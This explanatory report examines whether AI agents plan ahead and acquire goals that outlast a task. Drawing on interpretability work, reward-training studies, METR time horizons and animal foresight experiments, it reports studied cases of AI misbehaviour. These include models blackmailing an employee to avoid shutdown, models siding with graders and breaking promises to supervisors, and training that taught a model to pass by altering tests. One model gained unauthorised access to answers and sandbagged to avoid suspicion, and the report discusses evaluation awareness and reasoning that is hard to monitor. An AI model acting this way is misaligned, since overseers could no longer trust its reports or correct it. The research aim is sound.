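The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

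To test whether these features mattered, the researchers turned them down and turned up a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, which then led up to "habit" instead. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became one about a green meadow.

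The model represented a word before writing it, and this representation affected the words it wrote in between. This meets the definition of foresight, based on the same kind of evidence as for the Sokoban agent. But the model planned only one line of verse ahead, which is seven words in the rabbit example.

It is unclear how often the model plans ahead. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model sometimes improvises. Developers usually give commercial models such as Haiku some reward training, so a study of this model can't show that imitation alone produced the plan.

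Results from other models are mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when they altered that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. As with the agents in ForageWorld, information about the future can be present in a network without guiding its behavior.

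Models can also look ahead when they write code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a model writing a program to form the largest possible number from some digits. A feature for the word "sort" was active before the model reached the line that sorted the digits. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model started a different program that did not sort.

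### How far ahead the models look

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) measured how far ahead models plan by trying to predict a model's next eight tokens from its internal state at one moment in its written reasoning. The top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for the six after that. The range was longer on tasks with a very regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. The researchers also tried to predict at the start how long the reasoning would be, and concluded that a precise overall plan does not form early.

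Predicting exact tokens is a strict test, however, because a person can plan a whole journey without knowing what the eighth word of their description will be. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used a looser test, measuring how much the network's activity before it starts to answer has in common with its activity later in the answer. This overlap disappeared within a few tokens when models produced strings that followed a grammar, but it stayed level or grew when they had to find a path.

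The researchers had trained these models only to predict tokens, so the longer range on path-finding can't have come from reward. But it may not reflect a plan. The start and destination matter throughout a route, so a network that only kept them in memory would also show a lasting overlap.

Language models can also write their plans down, which makes the short range of their internal planning less limiting. A model that writes "first find two numbers that multiply to 32" can consult that sentence at every later token. Written reasoning doesn't always determine the answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. But written reasoning improves results on many hard problems, and most of the debate about imitation and reward concerns where models learned to reason this way.

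### Two models and a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took the base version of each, which had learned to predict text but had no reward training, and gave both the same reward training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1.

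Both models were poor at the game at first. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and got more of them right. It finished at about 60% accuracy, and Llama finished at about 30%.

The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' writing: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before the reward training, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a version of Llama more than twenty times its size.

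To test whether this head start explained the difference, the researchers prepared Llama in several ways before its reward training. Some versions were trained to imitate 1,000 attempts at Countdown written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. Others were trained on additional mathematical text, chosen either because it contained the four behaviours or because it lacked them.

| Model | Preparation before reward training | Result after reward training |
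|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | about 60% |
| Llama | none | about 30% |
| Llama | attempts showing all four behaviours | equal to Qwen or better |
| Llama | the same behaviours, but only wrong answers | the same as with correct answers |
| Llama | attempts with blank or filler text as reasoning | about 30–35% |
| Llama | mathematical text rich in the behaviours | similar to Qwen |
| Llama | mathematical text with few of the behaviours | limited improvement |

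The wrong answers are the most informative part of the experiment because they showed Llama how to detect a failure and try something else without teaching it which answers were correct. Filler text of the same length did not help, so Llama needed examples of these behaviours, not just practice at writing longer answers.

Reward was still essential, because nothing in imitating wrong answers would push a model towards right ones. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoals and working backwards, the two most like planning. A game with three or four numbers doesn't require much planning, since a player can try one combination after another. Late in training, Qwen did roughly that, and stopped commenting on its failures. Reward training favours whatever works on the task, which may not involve looking ahead.

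The experiment tested only small models on one game, and Llama might have discovered the behaviours by itself in a longer run. Claude wrote the attempts at Countdown used in the preparation, and a larger Qwen model rewrote the mathematical documents, so neither was ordinary human text. When Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from mathematical text collections, they found little checking or backtracking, perhaps because people usually publish a finished solution without their false starts. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get these habits by imitation, but not where Qwen got them.

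### Reward without worked examples

The best-known evidence that planning comes from reward is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers and applied reward training directly to its base model. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format, so nobody showed the model how to reason.

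According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps, often with words such as "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment".

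R1-Zero had no worked examples during its reward training, but its base model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) points out that researchers have since found backtracking and checking in base models that have had no reward training. The "aha moment" may therefore have been the model doing more often what it could already do, though its scores did improve either way.

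DeepSeek went back to imitation for its next model, R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so the company collected thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning and trained R1 on them before using reward (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek also found that small models did better when they imitated a large model's reasoning than when they were given the same reward training.

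### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers test whether reward training has added an ability by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose reward training raises p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 5% to 60%. The trained model looks far more capable if each model gets only one attempt. But if each gets 64, the base model succeeds 96% of the time and the trained model almost always, so the base model could evidently solve the problem before the training.

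*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises an influential 2025 study by Yue and colleagues of models trained with reward on checkable problems. The trained models usually did better than their base models on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. This suggests that reward training mostly made existing solutions more frequent and sometimes made rarer ones disappear.

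*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so it could already solve these problems before reward training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites a finding that starting a Qwen3 base model's answer with a cue such as "Alright" produced much of the improvement that reward training does.

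A good reason to expect such results is that reward training has nothing to strengthen if the model never solves a problem. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only about a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The model therefore learns least from the problems that most need a new approach.

Longer training may get around this. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a 2025 study called ProRL, which argued that prolonged reward training lets models solve some problems that the base model fails even with a great many attempts. In the study with the 29 problems, the researchers resumed training after progress seemed to have stopped, and another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that ignored formatting. The model's reasoning did improve, but it may only have been producing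 existing solutions more often.

Reward might also create abilities by improving simpler ones until they work in combination, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so it has only a 6% chance of success in 64 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problem on 35% of single attempts. This looks like a new ability by the pass@k test, although the model could already do every step.

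The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. A model that can carry out ten steps in a row can do things its base model almost never could, which matters more to users than whether the base model could already do each step. But the individual steps matter for explaining where planning comes from. The evidence suggests that language models learn the basic techniques of written planning mostly from imitation, and that reward training makes them use these techniques more reliably and for longer.

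Reward can create planning without imitation, as it did in the Sokoban agent, which had nothing to imitate. An agent that moves at random in Sokoban will occasionally push a box onto a target, so reward has something to strengthen from the start. A language model that began by producing random tokens would practically never answer a competition problem correctly, so it first learns by imitation to produce some correct answers, which reward can then strengthen.

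### How long a task agents can finish

Reward training has helped AI agents complete longer tasks, especially in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. The usual measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is likely to complete. "Likely" usually means a 50% success rate.

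*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

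The exact length of the time horizons is uncertain, partly because most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but hardly affect the doubling time.

The length also depends heavily on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks inside OpenAI without human help. The writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that if agents must succeed 80% of the time,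 their horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

All these figures measure task horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the figures don't measure how long an agent works. They also don't measure how far ahead it looks. METR's own example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent could do a week's worth of human work this way by recording what it has tried and dealing with whichever error comes next. Its planning horizon might then be no longer than one repair, like that of the lorry driver who follows her navigation device one turn at a time.

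Another agent might write a plan for the whole job at the start, follow it to the end, and get the same score. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the written plan partway through and checking whether the later work changed too, much as Bush and colleagues did with the routes inside the Sokoban agent. Even an agent that planned the whole week might have no goals for anything after the job was finished.

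## Whether language models have goals that outlast a task

To show that a language model has a long-horizon goal, researchers would need to see it give up something in its present task for an outcome that comes after the task. For example, a coding agent might leave a program unfinished to copy itself to another computer. If the agent only asks for more computing power and uses it to finish the program, the task is enough to explain the request. The agent would also have to make such sacrifices without being told to pursue the later outcome, and in varied settings, because a single odd act could be a habit left over from training on similar cases.

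That last condition is hard to meet because the instructions often supply the goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 2025 test in which a model handles a company's email. The model learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models that blackmailed Kyle often reasoned that their main goal was to serve American interests, and that they couldn't do so if they were shut down. The models had been given that goal, and survival was a means to it, although the blackmail looks like a wish to survive.

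A model may also be acting on the goals of a character it is playing. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in a story would. A goal that weakens when the character's name changes is poor evidence of a lasting preference. Still, a model that played the same character in every setting, unprompted, would act on that character's goals as if they were its own.

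### Survival and resources at each stage of training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models trained by reward are more likely than models tuned on human preferences to pursue intermediate aims that would help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or surviving. The title refers to a thought experiment about a machine that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. The paper's benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people, and pretending to share their aims.

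In one task, the model helps to organise a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt includes a request for steps that "humans may not immediately notice". In another, it manages a project and reads that its boss may replace it if he thinks it can't finish. Both prompts give the model a goal and nearly invite it to cheat to achieve it. The model also gives nothing up, because it only writes about what it would do.

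Finished models usually differ in size and data as well as in reward, so comparing them can't easily isolate the effect of reward. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead ran the benchmark on 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers had released from different points in its training. The model first imitated prepared answers, then learned from pairs of answers which one was preferred, and finally earned reward for answers that a computer could check. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

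| Stage of training | Responses showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reward training, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that reward training first raised the rate of the behaviour and then lowered it. The early rise is doubtful, because each task counts for 1.3 percentage points and the versions before and after the peak, at steps 175 and 275, scored 34% and 38%, no higher than before reward training began. The later fall is better supported. Between imitation and the final version, the behaviour disappeared in 13 tasks and appeared in only three. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in fifty. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% after imitation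 to 22% at the end.

We might expect this fall, because rewarding correct mathematics and code gives a model no direct reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. But the training may only have made the model less likely to write about such things. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Reward training often lengthens a model's reasoning, so the later versions may have reached this limit before writing what they would do. The judging was also uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on 69% of responses on average and on only 55% at the peak.

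The benchmark gives no sign that reward training steadily strengthens these aims, at least in this family of models. It can't show whether any version of the model had a goal of its own, because the prompts supplied the goals.

### Money now or money later

Economists measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and researchers have given language models the same questions. For people, a common formula is

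value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

where a larger k means less patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of k below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 180 days is worth about $30 now to a typical person and more than $52 to a model.

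A patient answer needn't come from caring about the future, though. The money is hypothetical, and a language model loses nothing by waiting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a model that made an impatient choice and, when asked why, explained that it had no use for money and had estimated what a typical person would do. The example can't establish that the model chose this way, since models' explanations of their own answers are often unreliable. But the explanation is plausible, because models learn to imitate text that is full of people's choices.

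The choices are also inconsistent. Someone who weighs a reward against a delay should wait more often as the extra payment grows, but most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not show this pattern. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that writing out their reasoning made one small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

Another experiment gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The choice sometimes came with a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Even then, Qwen3-4B, the small model studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the two options. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

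Qwen3-4B represents time in a way that can affect its choices. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with the long term, the odds of a long-term answer rose to about 3.4 times their usual level. To show a lasting preference, the model would also have to choose the same option when the experimenter swaps the order.

### Keeping to an instructed goal

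If a model had a goal of its own, it should keep pursuing that goal despite distractions. In *Technical Report* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues tested the related question of whether agents keep to a goal that someone has given them. The agents ran a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profit or minimise emissions, while news and messages pushed them towards the other aim. The simulations could run to more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent departed from its instructions to some degree over time, which is known as goal drift.

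Later models drift much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while models that reason before answering resisted it better. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments.

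In another experiment, the researchers changed the instructions after 15 rounds from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched to the new goal. The models that kept pursuing profit could still read the record of their earlier trades and may simply have continued the pattern, though an observer who didn't know about the earlier instructions might conclude that they cared about profit for its own sake.

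If a model has a lasting goal of its own, the goal should reappear without the earlier text. Researchers could test this by clearing that text, giving the model an unrelated job and seeing whether it still sacrificed anything for profit. The experiments by Menon and colleagues don't include this test, so they measure how well a model follows instructions and how strongly earlier text can pull it away from them. A model that better resists this pull is more reliable at long tasks. It would also be more dangerous if it had a harmful goal, but its resistance isn't evidence that it has one.

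### Working for the grader

Reward training might produce a goal more directly, by making models seek reward itself. This is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that seeks a high score and a model that tries to do what its users ask will act alike whenever doing what users ask earns a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, separated these two goals by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

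Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how an AI model behaves, so neither copy had an example to imitate. Both copies were then given ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over its users'.

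This resembles the devaluation test for rats, except that the documents change which action the model expects to produce an outcome, not how much it values the outcome. A fixed habit of writing code in one style would not change with the documents.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reward training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader on average, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

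The researchers also used documents in which honesty conflicted with completing a task. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
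| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at nearly the same rate, around 87%, before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. But it mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would score well.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained the model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by altering the tests. Belief about the grader shifted the original model's coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew much less, from 2 points to 15.

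This is the best evidence so far that reward training can give a language model a goal nobody intended. But it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents could have side effects because it creates a slightly different model. There is also evidence from inside models. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation affected what the model did, as the planned routes did in the Sokoban agent.

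The goal may still have a short horizon, since a model that cares only about its score on the present task has no reason to work for anything later. Højmark and colleagues distinguish such a model from one that pleases its grader to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The second model would need a long-horizon goal, but their method gives the same result for both.

In one reported incident, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This doesn't show that it cared about anything after the task, because someone who caught it cheating could have thrown out its answer to that same task.

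A variation on the document method could distinguish the two kinds of model. Researchers could lead a model to believe that if it scores high on a certain kind of puzzle, developers will retrain it and change its values. A model that cared only about its present score would still do its best on those puzzles. If a model deliberately did worse on them in several unrelated settings, without being told to protect its values, it would meet all the conditions for a long-horizon goal.

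### Values learned from text

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that reward training was not the main cause of the blackmail. In their view, Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations, so it didn't prepare the models to act as agents. In unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what they had learned about how an AI behaves from ordinary text, which probably included science fiction.

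To test this, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. With a large enough collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Examples of good behaviour were less effective on their own. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the AI always behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a *user* facing a dilemma reduced it nearly to zero, with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of scenarios similar to the tests.

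The benefits of the documents also lasted through later reward training. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that reward had not caused the problem. But their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reward for solving hard problems would create unwanted goals. The o3 results give more reason to worry that it would.

Text can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about different sets of values and then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models learned different values depending on the documents. A model's values therefore depend on more than the behaviour that developers reward or demonstrate.

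It is less clear that these values amount to lasting goals. The documents may teach a model more about how Claude would act, which it uses when it plays Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found that models still answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about their own.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the stories and the advice, because Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem with other training. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. A value that strongly affects a model's behaviour, but only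 in a few kinds of situation, isn't much like a long-horizon goal.

### Models that suspect a test

The companies' own assessments give little support to the idea that current models secretly pursue lasting goals, but they have become less reassuring. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged it very unlikely that the company's models had severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. These judgements concern harm, which a model can do without a long-horizon goal, for example by pursuing its present task too aggressively.

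The risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, evidence from inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Discussing the Mythos 5.2 figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

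A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects someone to check, which would hide a harmful goal. It may also play along with a dramatic scenario because it doesn't believe anyone could get hurt, which would make a harmless model look dangerous. Højmark and colleagues saw models reason that they should follow the user's preference because a grader would reward that choice. This was one reason they changed the models' beliefs by training them on documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

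Researchers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, but this is becoming harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that read a model's internal activity can partly make up for this. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, one such method found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was thinking about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one.

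## What the animal results predict for trained agents

Tests of today's models can't settle what further reward training will produce, and the animal experiments might seem to help with that question. Jays and apes have no language, yet they provide for the future, so perhaps any agent that learns from reward will come to do the same. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

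1. Animals without language act for future needs.
2. They do so by foresight.
3. They acquired this foresight by learning within their own lifetimes.
4. AI agents trained by reward resemble these animals in the ways that matter.
5. Therefore such agents will acquire long-horizon goals.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each is 70% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. But the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, because an AI agent might acquire long-horizon goals in a way that no animal does. A fault in the argument therefore weakens the animal evidence for such goals but is not evidence against them.

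### From useful behaviour to learned foresight

Animals clearly do things that serve their future needs, as when squirrels bury nuts. There is less evidence that they act for a need they don't have at the time. It comes mainly from jays that stored food they had just eaten their fill of, and from squirrel monkeys that took less of a food that would make them thirsty. The tool experiments with apes and ravens don't add to this evidence, because the animals already wanted the food when they chose their tools.

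It is plausible but unproven that animals do this by foresight. Osvath and Persson write that their exchange experiment "did not attempt to directly study future planning", only behaviour that is future-oriented in its effect. An ape might take the token because training had made it attractive, and later hand it over because it had also learned to do that, without connecting the two acts. Raby's jays and the New Caledonian crows are the best cases for foresight, but the jays could be following an inborn rule to store food where they have been hungry, and the crows could have learned which tool goes with which apparatus.

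Even if jays do have foresight, they may not have learned it. Raby's birds learned in six days which room had no breakfast. If they then used that fact to prepare for the morning, they must already have had the ability to do so, and they could have inherited it just as they inherited the urge to bury things. The same is true of the apes and ravens, which learned facts and skills in their experiments. Nobody traced how they acquired foresight, if they have it.

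An experimenter could investigate this by raising two groups of young jays. One group would always find its stored food, while the other would always find its stores empty and get fresh food instead. The second group should still hide food, since scrub-jays keep doing so even when they never get any back. If jays learn to look ahead because they are rewarded for it, only the first group should later pass Raby's test. If both groups pass, the birds didn't need that reward to look ahead.

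The Sokoban agent is already better evidence that reward can produce foresight than any bird experiment is. Animal experiments would add something only if they provided evidence about much longer spans of time or about lasting goals.

### Whether training resembles evolution or a lifetime

Lind finds it paradoxical that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at chess and Go, while many who study animals dismiss it as too simple to explain flexible behaviour. The chess and Go programs also search through possible moves, which Lind's simulated ravens can't do. His model closely resembles some reinforcement learning used in AI, which supports the premise that animals and AI agents are alike. But it also undermines the argument that animal foresight suggests AI agents could acquire long-horizon goals. If ravens learn as the model does, they don't need foresight, and an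 AI agent that resembles them may not need it either.

*Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) sets a useful standard for comparing animals with AI agents. It separates what people have observed in squirrels, the weakest conclusion those observations support, and any guess about AI. For example, grey squirrels recover their own buried nuts more accurately than nearby nuts that other squirrels buried. This implies that they remember places and don't rely on smell alone. The idea that AI agents would work better with a similar memory is a hypothesis that needs its own test. The paper claims a likeness only "at the level of demand, not mechanism". Jays and AI agents also face the same demand, to act now for a later benefit, but they may meet it in different ways.

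*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) suggests that the ability to plan for the future, long seen as a mark of biological intelligence, also appears to emerge in artificial agents. But its foraging agent used DreamerV2, a method in which the agent learns a model of its world and practises inside it. Because the designers had built prediction into the method, the result can't show that reward alone leads agents to predict.

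It also isn't obvious which part of an animal's history AI training corresponds to. One possibility is evolution, since natural selection changes genes over many lives and training changes a network's connections over many episodes. The agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained in ForageWorld fit this comparison well. A trained agent begins each life with the same connections, much as an animal begins with its genes, and it stores what it learns about the new arena in its memory. Evolution has produced squirrels that bury nuts before they have ever seen a winter. If training is like evolution, it could produce agents that prepare for events they don't foresee.

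Training may instead resemble the learning of a single animal. Reward training can strengthen particular moves, whereas natural selection depends mostly on how often an animal reproduces. Commenters discussing Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) estimated that each life contributes only a few bits of information to evolution.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that AI training also differs from evolution because it can skip a step. Evolution selects drives such as hunger, which then shape what an animal learns to want, whereas AI programmers can write the reward function themselves. Byrnes thinks this probably makes the result easier to control, although he also thinks nobody yet knows what reward function to write.

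The amounts of experience involved suggest that an agent's training corresponds to both an animal's evolution and its growing up. The ravens and jays had at most a few dozen practice trials before their tests, whereas the Sokoban agent had the equivalent of years of practice. A jay's week in Raby's cage is therefore most like a fully trained agent's first encounter with a new puzzle. The animal experiments are thus a better guide to testing trained agents than to predicting what training will produce.

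Reward also differs from hunger. According to Byrnes, the brain's reward function makes eating good when the animal is hungry. Hunger returns every day, so a jay will be hungry tomorrow and could prepare for that today. An AI agent does not have to detect its reward at all. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) stresses that reward training leaves open which goals, if any, the agent acquires.

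Most AI agents therefore have nothing like tomorrow's hunger, but designers can build in such a need, as they did in ForageWorld. An experimenter could let a ForageWorld agent drink its fill, then offer it two equally good food patches, one beside a lake and the other so far from water that the agent would be thirsty before it could drink again. If the agent chose the patch by the lake, it might be acting for a future need. But it could also be following a habit formed over many lives, so researchers would have to find a representation of the coming thirst and alter it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's representations of its routes.

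### From tomorrow's breakfast to a lasting goal

Even if all four premises were true, they would suggest at most that reward-trained agents will look further ahead, not that they will acquire long-horizon goals. A jay that foresees breakfast may have no goal beyond that meal. None of the experiments tested whether an animal has a lasting preference about outcomes weeks or years away, or gives up anything for such an outcome.

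An argument that trained agents acquire long-horizon goals therefore has to be based on how training works. Events after an episode ends don't directly affect training, but Carlsmith describes several ways a model might still acquire goals about those events.

The simplest way a model could acquire a long-horizon goal is that training fails to distinguish a short goal from a long one. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins in a game might learn to want coins in this game, or coins over all time. If it doesn't know that other games exist, both goals produce the same behaviour. A model that already understands its training could also develop a broad interest, such as wanting to learn as much as possible about the universe.

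Training might also favour a long-term goal because a model with one might try to score well now so that developers wouldn't change its goals. But training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which usually has to improve the score. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the connections in his brain would make him devote himself to the far future. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, however, because people have also wrongly thought that small steps could never produce an eye.

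He gives reasons for and against expecting such goals. Goals don't naturally come with a time limit. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care whether someone solves it afterwards. But if it spends those five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it will get no reward, and training will weaken whatever led it to write the letter.

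Models may also measure time in steps or words instead of days. A model may learn to finish within 100 clicks, but those clicks could take a minute or a year. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely.

Developers can try to remove such goals by offering a model more coins later if it accepts fewer now, then training it to refuse. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the offer to avoid being changed.

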